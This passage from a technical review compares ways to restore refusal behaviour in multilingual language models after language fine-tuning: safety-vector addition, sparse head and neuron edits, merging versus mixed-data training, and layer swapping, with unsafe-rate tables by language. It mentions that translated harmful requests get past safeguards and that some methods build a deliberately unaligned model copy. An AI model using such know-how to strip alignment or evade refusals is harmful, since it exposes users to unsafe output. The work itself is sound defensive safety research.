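| Chinese | 15.3% | 55.7% | 38.9% |

In English and Vietnamese the safety vector undid a little over 60% of the damage, but in Chinese only about 40%. The model tuned on English instructions shows much the same weakness, with its unsafe rate on the Chinese questions falling from 54.6% to 36.7%, so tuning on Chinese doesn't seem to be what makes the Chinese loss harder to repair. An unsafe rate of 39% is still far too high for a product, and more than twice Llama 2 Chat's rate in Chinese before tuning.

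The repair worked better when the team trained all the weights. The Chinese-tuned model's unsafe rate fell from 28.9% to 7.1% on the English questions and from 39.8% to 21.8% on the Vietnamese questions. The figures for the Chinese questions are probably a copying error, because both results with the safety vector match the Vietnamese LoRA results to two decimal places.

Adding the vector lowered the Hindi-tuned models' unsafe rate on the English test from 21.2% to 6.2% for the model trained with LoRA, and from 8.0% to 1.3% for the model with all weights trained. The 1.3% rate is slightly below Llama 2 Chat's own. These models were tested only in English, so it is unknown whether they refuse harmful requests in Hindi.

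Some CatQA questions were also used to estimate the safety vector, so the benchmark is not a fully independent test. Results on three other English sets are somewhat reassuring. On one of them, which covers 98 topics in areas such as science and history, the fully trained Chinese model's unsafe rate fell from 12.4% to 1.5%. The Chinese and Vietnamese results have no such independent check.

The models lost little ability. On a Chinese test of everyday reasoning, the LoRA model's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 64.2%, and the fully trained model stayed at 65.8%. On a Hindi test of whether one sentence follows from another, the losses were 0.9 and 0.2 points. Both tests are multiple-choice, so they might not show a decline in the quality of longer answers. Using DARE to drop 30% of the fine-tuning changes beforehand lowered the Chinese LoRA model's unsafe rate on the English questions a little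 further, to 12.7%, but also reduced its reasoning accuracy to 63.0%.

The coefficient of 0.5 was probably too low for safety. When Bhardwaj and colleagues varied it on the Chinese-tuned model, accuracy stayed close to its original level up to a coefficient of about 1, and safety rose to that of Llama 2 Chat. A team should try a wider range of coefficients and choose one by testing with questions in its own language.

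### Chichewa and Māori on Gemma 3

*BYOL* ("Bring Your Own Language"), which researchers at Microsoft's AI for Good lab published in January 2026, applies the idea to two languages with far less text. They are Chichewa, a Bantu language of Malawi, and Māori, the Indigenous language of New Zealand.

The researchers continued the pretraining of Google's Gemma 3 on 433 million tokens for Chichewa and 745 million for Māori. These were equal parts real text in the language, text translated from English, and English. They removed toxic material from this data, then fine-tuned each model on instructions in both languages. They merged each expert with Google's chat version of Gemma 3 by giving each of the two sets of changes its own coefficient:

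θ_merged = θ_pretrained + α(θ_chat − θ_pretrained) + β(θ_expert − θ_pretrained)

The α term is Gemma 3's chat vector, and the β term is the language expert's task vector. The researchers required α and β to add up to 1, so every merge is a linear average, with weight λ on the expert and 1 − λ on the chat model. They therefore never tested the chat-vector method applied to a fine-tuned model, which would set both to 1 and add the whole chat vector to the whole expert.

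They chose λ by accuracy in the target language and in English, and did not use any measure of safety. For the 4-billion-parameter Chichewa model, the average Chichewa score rose from 36.9 at λ = 0, which is the plain chat model, to a peak of 51.7 at λ = 0.7. The English score peaked at 0.3, and the average of the Chichewa and English scores peaked at 0.6. The curve for Māori was similar. The final models are therefore 60% language expert and 40% Gemma chat model.

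The safety results come from three benchmarks. BBQ measures social bias, ToxiGen measures how well a model handles toxic statements about groups of people, and RealToxicityPrompts measures how often a model continues a text in a toxic way. Higher scores are better on BBQ and ToxiGen, while lower scores are better on RealToxicityPrompts.

| 4B model (Gemma 3, 2026) | BBQ | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts |
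|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 chat model | 59.3 | 81.5 | 0.35 |
| Chichewa expert before merging | 48.7 | 42.5 | 4.79 |
| Chichewa merged model | 54.3 | 77.6 | 1.44 |
| Māori expert before merging | 45.8 | 43.3 | 5.87 |
| Māori merged model | 55.4 | 79.5 | 1.53 |

The Chichewa merge recovered about nine-tenths of the loss on ToxiGen, three-quarters on RealToxicityPrompts and half on BBQ. The 12-billion-parameter merges matched or slightly beat Gemma 3 on the first two benchmarks, but they still produced toxic continuations four times as often as the chat model (0.85 against 0.21).

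All three benchmarks are in English, and none consists of harmful requests that a model should refuse. The results show that averaging with the chat model restores much of its English behavior, but not whether the merged model would explain how to make a weapon to someone who asked in Chichewa. The small share of the chat model in the merge is a concern here. In the Chinese experiments, half a chat vector was enough for a model that was already fairly safe, but far too little for one that was not. The Chichewa merge uses 40% of a chat vector, and its language expert scored badly even on the English tests.

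The researchers warn against relying on merging alone because further training can reverse safety alignment, and because English tests miss failures in other languages, including attacks that simply translate a harmful request. They recommend separate test sets for harmful requests, bias and toxicity in each language, partly written by its speakers. They also suggest training guard models, which screen requests and answers, for single languages or small language families.

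### Instruction following as a warning sign

Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026) tested more languages and merging rules in *Merge and Conquer* but did not measure safety. They continued pretraining Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B on about 3.5 billion tokens each of Basque, Galician, Catalan and Spanish. Then they merged each result with the model's instruction-tuned version.

The merges generally improved knowledge and translation in the three smaller languages. With linear averaging, the Basque merge of Llama 3.1 rose from 49.3 to 58.4 on multiple-choice tests. Following instructions was another matter. Valero and colleagues measured it with IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as including a certain keyword. These are the percentages of instructions that the 8-billion-parameter models followed in each language:

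| Model | Basque | Galician | Catalan | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 40.2 | 58.7 | 52.0 | 63.8 |
| Merged by linear averaging | 40.0 | 47.9 | 47.0 | 50.1 |
| Merged by task arithmetic | 50.7 | 35.0 | 42.1 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3 Instruct | 54.1 | 76.0 | 74.6 | 80.7 |
| Merged by linear averaging | 43.4 | 63.1 | 59.5 | 66.8 |
| Merged by task arithmetic | 55.9 | 76.2 | 77.7 | 81.0 |

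These results matter for safety because a merge that weakens instruction following may weaken refusals too. On Qwen3, linear averaging lost 11 to 15 points and task arithmetic lost none, which fits the dilution that averaging causes. But on Llama 3.1, task arithmetic raised the Basque score by ten points and cut the Galician score by 24, even though the team used the same procedure and about the same amount of text for both languages.

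Valero and colleagues also varied how much weight the language model received. More weight generally made instruction following worse, and task-arithmetic merges broke down at coefficients of about 1.5 and above. They recommend values from 0.5 up to just under 1. They found no rule that was best for every language and model, so a good result in Spanish is weak evidence about a merge in Galician, and the same should be true of unsafe rates.

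### The case for changing fewer weights

All these methods change nearly every weight in the model. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, argue that this is too coarse, and they criticize RESTA in particular. They write that adding a vector to all the weights gives no control over the parts that handle a particular language, so it often reduces general ability more than necessary. They also object that RESTA requires creating an unaligned model, which is itself a risk, and that the resulting vector depends on which harms the data covered.

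An earlier method shows what a narrower edit can look like. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *Soteria*, changed about 3% of a model's weights, all of them in attention heads. A head is one of the parallel units inside a layer's attention part, and Llama 3.1 8B has 32 of them in each of its 32 layers. The method has four steps:

1. Translate simple tasks into the target language, such as naming a country's capital or an opposite of a word. Give the model prompts with a few solved examples, and record the average output of every head.
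2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that the model tends to fail. Put one head's recorded average back in, and measure how much more probable the correct answer becomes. Repeat this for every head.
3. Keep the heads that help most. They are the ones that matter for doing tasks in that language.
4. Compute the difference between a copy of the model trained toward harmful behavior and the original model. Set it to zero everywhere except in the matrices that carry the chosen heads' output to the rest of the network, and subtract what is left.

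Subtracting a harmful direction amounts to adding a safe one, so the last step is close to RESTA with most of the vector set to zero. The objection about unaligned copies therefore applies to Soteria too. Heads are selected for their usefulness in ordinary tasks in a language rather than for their effect on safety, on the assumption that harmful answers in that language depend on the same heads.

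Banerjee and colleagues compared the methods on the MultiJail prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. They used RESTA as a baseline, along with a TIES-style edit that subtracted the largest 3% of the harmful changes, and Safety Arithmetic, a repair method developed mainly in English. These are approximate unsafe rates for the high-resource group of languages, which consists of English, Chinese, German, French and Spanish:

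| Method | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen2 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 30–40% | 28–30% |
| RESTA | 30–35% | 20–25% |
| TIES-style edit | 30–35% | 20–25% |
| Safety Arithmetic | 25–30% | 20–25% |
| Soteria | 15–20% | 15–20% |

RESTA barely helped Llama 3.1 and helped Qwen2 somewhat. Banerjee and colleagues report RESTA's results only as averages over groups of languages, not for single languages such as Bengali or Tamil. They describe similar trends for the mid-resource group (Hindi, Arabic, Thai and Bulgarian) and the low-resource group (Bengali, Tamil and Telugu), with Soteria again the lowest.

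The most informative comparison is with the TIES-style baseline, which changed about as many weights as Soteria but selected them by size. It did no better than RESTA, so changing few weights doesn't fully explain Soteria's lead. Which weights are changed seems to matter more, although the strength of each edit could also play a part.

One variant of Soteria, which edits the same set of heads for all twelve languages, has results for each language. On Llama 3.1, the unsafe rate fell from 41% to 10% in French, from 52% to 22% in Tamil and from 30% to 16% in Telugu, but only from 34% to 32% in Bengali. On Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, the edit made answers less safe in five of the twelve languages on a second benchmark that the team wrote itself. In Thai, the unsafe rate on that benchmark rose from 5% to 16%.

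The sizes of the improvements are uncertain. The text describing the MultiJail results gives starting rates often above 60% for low-resource languages, but the results table gives 30% to 52% for Llama 3.1 in those languages. The ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the exact rates. General ability held up well, with Llama 3.1's score on MMLU, a broad English knowledge test, going from 73.0 to 72.9.

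### Editing the neurons that respond to harm

Liang and colleagues choose their weights from the MLP parts of the network by identifying safety neurons directly. They run the model on harmful and harmless prompts and record how strongly each MLP neuron responds. A neuron counts as a safety neuron if its extra response to harmful prompts is more than two standard deviations above the average for its layer, or if its mean responses to the two kinds of prompt differ by more than one standard deviation.

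When the team amplified the English safety neurons while a model was running, the model gave fewer unsafe answers in several languages, but the size of the drop varied widely. Well-resourced languages shared more of their safety neurons with English than poorly resourced ones did. The team concluded that amplifying the English neurons is not enough for a language such as Bengali, and that the model's response to harmful Bengali requests has to be redirected toward its response to harmful English ones. This is compatible with Aziz and colleagues' finding that a general direction for harmfulness carries over to such languages, since a shared direction can still involve partly different neurons.

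The method then solves for a change Δ to the weights that feed the safety neurons. Let X_harm be the layer's inputs for harmful prompts in the target language, X_safe its inputs for harmless prompts, and W the current weights. The gap that the edit should close is

D = Y_English − X_harm W

where Y_English is how the safety neurons respond to the corresponding English prompts. The edit minimizes

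‖X_harm Δ − D‖² + a‖X_safe Δ‖² + b‖Δ‖²

The first term pulls harmful prompts toward the English response. The second penalizes any effect on harmless prompts, and the third keeps the change small. Because every term is a square, the best Δ has an exact formula and needs no gradual training:

Δ = (X_harmᵀX_harm + aX_safeᵀX_safe + bI)⁻¹ X_harmᵀD

The last step approximates Δ with a low-rank matrix, which has far fewer independent values. Ranks from 4 to 512 gave nearly the same safety on Llama 3.2 1B, so the useful part of the edit is quite simple. The choice of prompts mattered much more. Leaving out one of the two sets of prompts used to build the edit reduced accuracy on a multilingual mathematics test from 18.4% to 11.0%, and leaving out the other reduced it almost to zero.

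The team tested the edit on 313 harmful English prompts and machine translations into seven other languages, with a guard model as the judge. These are the unsafe rates before and after the edit for five of the eight languages:

| Language | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% → 0% | 1.9% → 1.3% | 5.1% → 1.0% |
| Japanese | 47.6% → 25.9% | 25.2% → 10.9% | 12.5% → 2.9% |
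| Thai | 22.0% → 9.6% | 7.0% → 1.3% | 8.6% → 3.8% |
| Bengali | 57.2% → 46.0% | 35.1% → 20.8% | 31.3% → 19.2% |
| Hebrew | 34.8% → 36.7% | 12.5% → 14.7% | 15.3% → 7.7% |

Safety improved a great deal in Japanese and Thai. It also improved in Bengali on all three models, but Bengali still had the highest unsafe rate on each. Safety in Hebrew got slightly worse on both Llama models. General ability mostly stayed close to its original level.

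Liang and colleagues did not include RESTA in these tests, so they have no measurements to support their criticism of it. They compared their edit with MPO, a training method that transfers safety preferences from English to other languages. On Qwen2.5 7B, MPO did much better than the edit in Bengali, with an unsafe rate of 8.0%, and applying both lowered the rate to 3.5%. On Llama 3.2 3B, the edit did better, with an unsafe rate of 20.8% compared with 29.1% for MPO.

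Both sparse methods also started from released models that had received no further training in the target language. RESTA is meant to repair a model after such training, but Soteria's comparison did not test RESTA under those conditions. For a team that has already trained a model on Bengali, the evidence for adding the whole vector is therefore more relevant, though it comes mostly from Chinese. The team could also restrict a safety vector to the heads or neurons that the sparse methods select, but it would have to test whether this helps.

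## Merging compared with training on mixed data

A team that still has its training data may not need to merge models, because it can train a single model on the safety and language examples together (data mixing). Merging is useful to such a team only if it produces a better model or saves work.

Teams that mix data decide how much emphasis to put on safety before training, by choosing the share of safety examples, while teams that merge models decide afterwards, by choosing the coefficients. Mixing has a built-in advantage because training can adjust the weights to suit both kinds of example. A merge has to combine changes from separate runs, and these may conflict.

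### The 2024 study on Aya 23

In 2024, Aakanksha and colleagues at Cohere published the most direct comparison of the two methods in several languages. They started from a version of Aya 23 8B, Cohere's open multilingual model of that year, that had no safety tuning, and worked in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian.

Their general data came from 10,000 English prompts in a public dataset, translated into the other languages. For the safety data, they used human-written attack prompts from Aya's red-teaming set as seeds to generate similar prompts with safe answers. They trained on three mixtures: no safety data, only safety data, and one safety example for every five general ones, which they call the 15% mix. They trained on each mixture with SFT and again with DPO.

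The merges combined the model trained without safety data and the safety-only model, using linear averaging, SLERP, TIES and DARE-TIES. The baseline was the model trained on the 15% mix.

GPT-4 judged the answers in two tests. In the safety test, it labeled answers to the English red-teaming prompts and their machine translations. The score is the reduction in harmful answers compared with Aya 23, so 58% means 58% fewer harmful answers, not that 42% of answers were harmful. In the general test, Dolly-200, it compared the new model's answers to 200 ordinary prompts in each language with Aya 23's. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the new model won.

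| Model (Aya 23 8B, 2024) | SFT: harm reduction | SFT: win rate | DPO: harm reduction | DPO: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety data | 41.4% | 70.0% | 39.2% | 70.7% |
| 15% mix | 56.6% | 67.4% | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| Safety data only | 64.4% | 64.8% | 68.2% | 75.0% |
| Linear merge | 49.1% | 76.0% | 48.6% | 75.0% |
| SLERP merge | 58.2% | 72.6% | 57.8% | 78.0% |
| TIES merge | 45.2% | 74.9% | 65.1% | 63.6% |
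| DARE-TIES merge | 56.1% | 70.0% | 55.9% | 78.5% |

Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that merging models works better than training on mixed data, with improvements of up to 8% in general performance and 10% in safety. These two maximums come from different models. Compared with the model trained on mixed data, the linear merge of SFT models had a win rate 8.6 points higher but did 7.5 points worse on harm. The TIES merge of DPO models did 10.4 points better on harm, but its win rate was 7.4 points lower.

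Merging had its strongest result with SLERP and DPO, which beat the model trained on mixed data by 3.1 points on harm and 7.0 points on win rate. The safety gain is modest. For every 100 harmful answers from Aya 23, the model trained on mixed data gave about 45 and the SLERP merge gave about 42.

Seven of the eight merges had a higher win rate than the mix, but only four were safer. On harm, the SFT merges were on average about 4.5 points worse than the mix. The DPO merges were on average about 2 points better, but only because of TIES; the other three averaged slightly worse than the mix. The study therefore gives much stronger support for merging as a way to improve general answers than as a way to make them safer.

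### Results by language

The averages also hide large differences between languages. These are the reductions in harmful answers for the 15% mix and the SLERP merge:

| Language | SFT mix | SFT merge | DPO mix | DPO merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69.1% | 64.4% | 68.8% | 56.1% |
| Hindi | 47.3% | 65.1% | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Arabic | 57.2% | 55.7% | 57.9% | 61.8% |
| French | 51.4% | 56.4% | 42.2% | 55.4% |
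| Spanish | 53.5% | 51.4% | 54.9% | 49.6% |
| Russian | 58.1% | 56.1% | 58.1% | 62.9% |

With SFT, SLERP's small average gain came entirely from Hindi and French. English, Arabic, Spanish and Russian all got slightly worse, and without Hindi the merge would average about one point below the mix. (The study's text gives the Hindi gain as about 12 points, but the figures in its table differ by nearly 18.) With DPO, four of the six languages improved, but English got almost 13 points worse.

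Training on mixed data worked especially badly in Hindi. Models trained without any safety data reduced harmful Hindi answers by 46.8% with SFT and 45.6% with DPO. Models trained on the mix reduced them by 47.3% and 42.7%, so adding safety data brought little or no benefit. The merged models did much better. This suggests that merging could help in other languages where mixing fails, but the evidence comes from one language, and nobody has explained why mixing failed there.

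In English, by contrast, the linear merge of DPO models reduced harmful answers by only 33.4%, while the two models it combined reduced them by 59.1% and 76.4%. A team that merges models to fix refusals in Hindi should therefore also retest English.

### A weak opponent

With DPO, the model trained on safety data alone beat the 15% mix by 13.5 points on harm and 4 points on win rate. A mix with more safety data would therefore probably have done better, but Aakanksha and colleagues report nothing between 15% and 100%. For the merges, they searched over five values for each model's contribution, so the study compares tuned merges with a mix at a single ratio.

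The merges also compare less favorably with the safety-only DPO model. The TIES merge had a lower win rate and reduced harm less. The linear merge had the same win rate but did almost 20 points worse on harm reduction. SLERP and DARE-TIES had win rates 3 to 3.5 points higher, but their harm reduction was 10 to 12 points lower, which makes them a worse choice for a team that cares mainly about refusals.

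One possible reason not to release the safety-only model is over-refusal, which neither test measured. Dolly-200 consists of ordinary requests, and a model can answer those well but still refuse a harmless question about household poisons, for example. With SFT, the safety-only model also had the lowest win rate of all, so there is a trade-off to resolve.

The safety training data derives from the same red-teaming set as the test prompts, so the reductions may be smaller on unrelated prompts. With 200 prompts per language, a win rate near 70% has a standard error of about 3 points, so small differences in a single language could be due to chance.

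### Merging models of single languages

Aakanksha and colleagues also merged by language. They fine-tuned six copies of Aya 23 with SFT, each on the 15% mix in a different language, and merged them with TIES. They chose TIES because the order of the models doesn't affect its result. The merged model did better than one trained on all six languages together, by up to 6.6 points on harm and 3.8 on win rate.

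TIES had produced the least safe model of the merging rules when it combined the SFT safety model with the SFT general model. It probably did better here because all six models had been trained on both tasks. Their weight changes from safety training should mostly have the same sign, so TIES discards fewer of them when it elects a sign for each parameter.

Merging only the English, French and Spanish models worked better still, by about 2 points on harm and 6 on win rate. Aakanksha and colleagues see this as evidence that languages interfere with each other in a merge. But they picked those three languages because they are closely related, so it is unclear whether the gain came from merging fewer models or from the languages' similarity. Either way, a team can't assume that a three-language merge will work as well after a fourth language is added.

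### How much weight to give the safety model

In a separate test of linear merging, the team varied the weight on the safety-only model. More weight led to fewer harmful answers but also a lower win rate. They report that a weight of 0.3 was enough for the merged model to give fewer harmful answers than the model trained on mixed data, and that the merged models had a higher win rate than that model at every weight.

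That would make merging clearly better, but in the main results the linear merge did worse on harm than training on mixed data, with both SFT and DPO. The two findings conflict unless the main comparison used a safety weight below 0.3. A weight of 0.3 is therefore worth trying, but the evidence doesn't establish it as a threshold.

The effect of extra safety weight on general quality may also depend on the training method. With SFT, the safety-only model had a lower win rate than the model trained without safety data, so giving it more weight should lower general quality. With DPO, the safety-only model had the higher win rate, so giving it more weight might not lower quality at all.

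### Merging before or after DPO

A team that uses both SFT and DPO can merge at either point. Aakanksha and colleagues tried both orders with SLERP:

| Order (Aya 23 8B, 2024) | Harm reduction | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then merge | 58.2% | 72.6% |
| SFT, then DPO, then merge | 57.8% | 78.0% |
| SFT, then merge, then DPO | 61.2% | 74.0% |

Running DPO after merging gave the safest model, 3.4 points safer than running it before merging, but its win rate was 4 points lower. The safety gain is plausibly because training after the merge can correct damage the merge caused. This order also takes less compute, since DPO runs once on the merged model instead of once on each expert. For a team whose main problem is lost refusals, merging first looks like the better choice, though the evidence comes from one merging rule tested on one model.

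### Later comparisons

In 2026, Shin and Hwang compared merged models with a model trained on mixed data. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the mixed-data model had an average unsafe rate of 38.7% across Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, compared with 31.4% to 38.0% for six kinds of merge. It also had the highest unsafe rate under their second judge model, at 26.0% compared with 18.7% to 24.6%. The result was less clear on Qwen3 8B, where the mixed-data model averaged 42.7%, about the same as task arithmetic (42.5%) and better than DARE (43.8%) and TIES (45.2%). The merges that swapped layers or parts of layers did better, at 38.1% to 40.0%.

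Much of the difference on Llama comes from Korean, where the mix had an unsafe rate of 37.1% and the best merge 12.8%. Without Korean, the mix averaged 39.2% and the merges averaged between 33.1% and 41.0%. In Swahili, the mix was safer than four of the six merges.

This mix was probably a weak baseline as well. Shin and Hwang had far more language examples than safety examples, so if they simply pooled the two sets, safety examples made up less than 3% of the mix, whereas a merge with equal weights takes half of each expert. Repeating the safety examples several times would have been an easy way to strengthen the mix. On Llama, the English safety expert alone was again safer than the model trained on the mix and every merged model, with an average unsafe rate of 24.2%.

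Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger set of mixes in a study that shares the title *Mix Data or Merge Models?* with the Aya 23 study. They compared three ways of mixing preference data against 12 existing merging methods and one of their own. The simplest mix set its proportions by rules of thumb. Of the other two, one chose examples with a reward model and the other with a measure of conflict between datasets. The researchers ran DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct, and did not test safety across languages.

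On Llama 3, training on the simplest data mix improved the combined score for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness by 3.9%, and training on the best mix improved it by 10.2%. The 12 existing merging methods improved it by 0.5% to 13.0%. Nine of them beat the simplest mix, but only three did at least as well as the best mix. The new merging method, RESM, improved the score by 15.0%. Whether merging works better than mixing data therefore depends heavily on how carefully the team builds its mix.

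The harmlessness part of that score averages a test of safe answers to harmful prompts with a test of over-refusal. On Llama 3, nearly all of the improvement came from the over-refusal test, where RESM raised the score from 27.0 to 69.3. Its score on harmful prompts fell slightly, from 91.2 to 89.9. The best mix scored 92.1 on harmful prompts, higher than all but one of the merges. On Mistral, most merges handled harmful prompts better than the best mix, so neither approach was consistently safer.

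In *MergeBench*, He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared merging with mixed training on Llama and Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained five experts from each base model, including one for safety and one for multilingual tasks. Mixed training generally gave better results on the five tasks, especially when the tasks did not conflict and the data could form a balanced mix. The merged models kept more of the base model's other abilities, such as reading comprehension and translation. The researchers suggest that small coefficients and sparse updates help preserve these abilities by keeping the merged model close to the base.

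They also found that merging works better on stronger models. The best merges of pretrained models with 2 to 3 billion parameters kept about 80% of the experts' performance, while those with 8 to 9 billion kept over 90%. A team with a very small model therefore has more reason to train on mixed data instead.

The newest comparison, *CoMerge* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, September 2026), merged five experts of the same kinds on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Merges without extra training data kept 92% to 99% of the safety expert's score, but only 86% to 94% of the multilingual expert's.

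To improve on this, Zheng and colleagues used DPO to learn the merging coefficients. They gave each expert its own coefficient for each of 289 groups of weights, 1,445 in all. For each training prompt, they treated the expert's answer as better than a plain merge's answer. The resulting model averaged 99.7% of the experts' scores, compared with 99.8% when they trained all the model's weights on the same answer pairs. The learned merge was better on safety (103% against 101%) and slightly worse on multilingual tasks (97% against 98%).

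This is impressive for so few trainable parameters, but the fully trained model also started from a merge. The comparison is therefore between ways to finish a merge, and it gives little evidence about mixing data from the start. Like *MergeBench*, it tested multilingual ability with knowledge and reasoning questions, not with harmful requests in other languages.

### A merged safety expert in a commercial model

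Cohere went on to use merging in a commercial product. Its technical report *Command A* (2025) describes a model with 111 billion parameters that supports 23 languages. Cohere first trained one model to follow instructions, then used SFT to train six experts from it, for safety, multilingual use, code, mathematics, long texts, and answering from retrieved documents. It merged the six, trained six new experts from the merged model with reinforcement learning or preference data, and merged those. It then "polished" the result with further SFT and preference training.

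In the preference stage of the safety expert's training, Cohere combined SFT examples that reinforced safe behavior with preference pairs that reinforced helpfulness. The company found preference training crucial for limiting over-refusal but less efficient than SFT at making the model safer.

Both merges were linear averages with weights set by manual search. Cohere also tried SLERP and task vectors but found no significant improvement. This is surprising because linear averaging gave the least safe of the DPO merges in the 2024 study. Model size may be one reason, as Command A is about 14 times as large as Aya 23 8B. At that scale, even large changes to the merging weights moved scores by only 2 or 3%. On average, the merged model scored 1.8% below the experts.

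The recipe also includes a good deal of data mixing. Cohere found that experts could damage each other's abilities in a merge, so it added a small amount of data from other domains to each expert's training. The multilingual data also included safety examples, and Cohere reports that polishing had the biggest effect on how safely and helpfully the model responded. Command A's refusals outside English therefore do not depend on an English safety expert alone, and a team that copies only the merging step should not expect the same result.

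Cohere tested safety in nine languages, using machine-translated prompts that multilingual annotators had corrected. In Japanese, Chinese, German, Korean and Arabic, no competing model did better than Command A on both safety and over-refusal. Cohere gives no results for a version of Command A trained on mixed data, so these results show that merging can be part of a successful recipe, but not that it works better than training on mixed data. Command A's 23 languages leave out Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, where open models have some of their highest rates of unsafe responses.

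### What each approach costs

Merging doesn't save much training when a team starts from scratch. As He and colleagues point out, training several experts takes about as much compute in total as training one model on all the data. Merging saves training later, when the team wants to change something. The table assumes that the team has or wants separate safety and language training from one base model.

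| Task | Data mixing | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the data | One team needs all of it | Each expert's data can stay with the team that owns it |
| Try five levels of safety for one language | Five training runs | Two training runs and five merges |
| Update the safety rules for 12 single-language models | 12 training runs | One training run and 12 merges |
| Add a language to a shared multilingual model | Retrain on everything, or train further and risk forgetting | Train one new expert and merge again |

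Each merge also needs testing, which can take more resources than any other step. Cohere tracked about 500 measures for Command A and says that merging takes few resources but evaluation takes many. When He and colleagues timed merges of Llama 3.2 3B, TIES and DARE took longest because each has two settings to tune, and plain averaging was fastest because it has none. They recommend starting with plain averaging and trying task arithmetic if validation data is available.

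Learning the coefficients is a compromise between merging without training and training all the weights. Zheng and colleagues needed 38.3 GPU-minutes on one GPU to reach their best result this way, while training all the weights took 95.9 GPU-minutes across four GPUs. Neither figure includes generating the answer pairs or training the five experts, which a team would also have to do.

Sometimes mixing isn't possible because the original training data isn't available. The Chichewa and Māori models in *BYOL* got their general chat abilities from Google's released Gemma 3 weights. To get the same result by mixing, the researchers would have needed Google's chat training data. For small teams that adapt a released model, this may be the strongest argument for merging.

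### When to mix and when to merge

Mixing is better when a team has all the data, wants one model for a fixed set of languages, and has the compute for a few training runs at different ratios. The mix should include a reasonable share of safety examples, in the target language if possible. The 3% in some mixes is probably too little, and even 15% was not enough for Hindi in the 2024 study. Mixing is also better for models of 2 or 3 billion parameters, which lose more in a merge.

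Merging is better when a safety-trained model is available but its safety data is not. It also suits a team that maintains many languages, expects to add more, or often changes its safety rules, because the team can reuse the same safety expert each time. It is worth trying when training on a reasonable mix of data has failed in a particular language.

A team can also combine merging with mixed-data training, as Cohere did, by adding some safety data to the language expert's training, merging, and then running a short round of preference training on the result. Before trying either method, the team should test the safety expert alone in the target language, because in both multilingual studies that expert was often safer than the mixed-data model and the merged models. If it already writes the language well enough, the team may not need to merge or train on mixed data.

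## Swapping layers between a safety model and a language model

The blending rules combine two experts' changes in every weight, so the changes can conflict anywhere in the model. Layer swapping takes each transformer layer whole from one expert or the other, which avoids conflicts inside a layer but discards whatever the other expert learned there. It therefore works well only if the two kinds of training matter in different layers. Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues designed the method in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) to improve mathematics in languages with little mathematics training data. Shin and Hwang applied it to safety in 2026.

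### Where mathematics and language training change a model

Bandarkar and colleagues started from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 transformer layers, numbered here from 0 (nearest the input) to 31. They trained mathematics experts on math word problems in English, and language experts on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali and Japanese. Each expert was trained on 30,000 to 40,000 examples.

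To see where training had changed the weights, the team counted the rows of each weight matrix that changed by more than a small threshold. The language experts changed most in attention, especially in the first two and last few layers, and their MLP parts barely changed below the last few layers. The mathematics experts hardly changed in the lower 16 layers, but both their attention and MLP parts changed in the upper half. The pattern is less clear in individual languages. In one Bengali expert, about half the rows of an attention matrix in layer 11 changed, almost as many as in layer 0.

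The team first tried to reduce merge conflicts by undoing the small changes in the mathematics experts. This failed because preserving the skill required keeping the changes to more than 70% of the weights. Undoing changes by location worked much better. The experts stayed as good at mathematics after the team reset their first five and last two layers to their original values.

Some of the mathematics experts' largest changes are in those outer layers. In one expert, 41% of the rows in the top layer's attention query matrix changed by more than the threshold, compared with under 1% in each of layers 2 to 28. A large change can therefore matter little for the skill, so any rule that chooses layers by the size of their changes may choose the wrong ones.

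The mathematics experts did not need their outer layers, so the team replaced them with the language expert's. Earlier research gave reason to expect this to work, as models trained mostly on English seem to convert other languages into an English-like internal form in their first layers and convert back in their last.

### How to build the swapped model

The method can be written as a short loop. Here L is the number of layers, b and u are the numbers of bottom and top layers from the language expert, and t_b and t_u are the numbers of transition layers next to those bottom and top layers. For a safety merge, the task expert is the safety expert.

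```python
for name in language_expert:
    l = layer_number(name)      # None for embeddings and output head
    average = (language_expert[name] + task_expert[name]) / 2
    if l is None:
        merged[name] = average
    elif l < b or l >= L - u:
        merged[name] = language_expert[name]
    elif l < b + t_b or l >= L - u - t_u:
        merged[name] = average  # transition zone
    else:
        merged[name] = task_expert[name]
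```

With b = 5, u = 2 and one transition layer at each end, layers 0 to 4 and 30 to 31 come from the language expert, layers 5 and 29 are averages, and layers 6 to 28 come from the task expert. (The algorithm as Bandarkar and colleagues print it has an "or" where it needs an "and", so a literal copy would never produce a transition zone.)

| Setting for 32 layers | Values that worked |
|---|---|
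| Bottom layers from the language expert | 3 to 5, with 5 as the default |
| Top layers from the language expert | 0 to 2 |
| Transition layers at each end | 0 to 2 |
| Weights in the transition zone | Half each, or adjusted for the size of each expert's changes |
| Embeddings and output head | Average of both experts |

Results were similar throughout these ranges. Results in Telugu, in which Llama was weakest, tended to be better with more layers from the language expert, while results in Japanese tended to be better with close to the minimum number.

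A transition zone is meant to smooth the change between layers that were trained with different neighbours. Bandarkar and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it. They suspect that their experts had trained too briefly to diverge, and expect the zones to matter after longer training or at higher learning rates. Shin and Hwang trained their safety expert at a learning rate 50 times the highest that Bandarkar and colleagues used for their experts, and their fixed swap had no transition layers. A team that copies Shin and Hwang's method therefore has more reason to try a transition zone.

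### Results in mathematics

The test was MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems that people translated into ten languages. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

| Language (Llama 3.1 8B, 2024) | Base | Language expert | Mathematics expert | Best averaging of all weights | Default layer swap |
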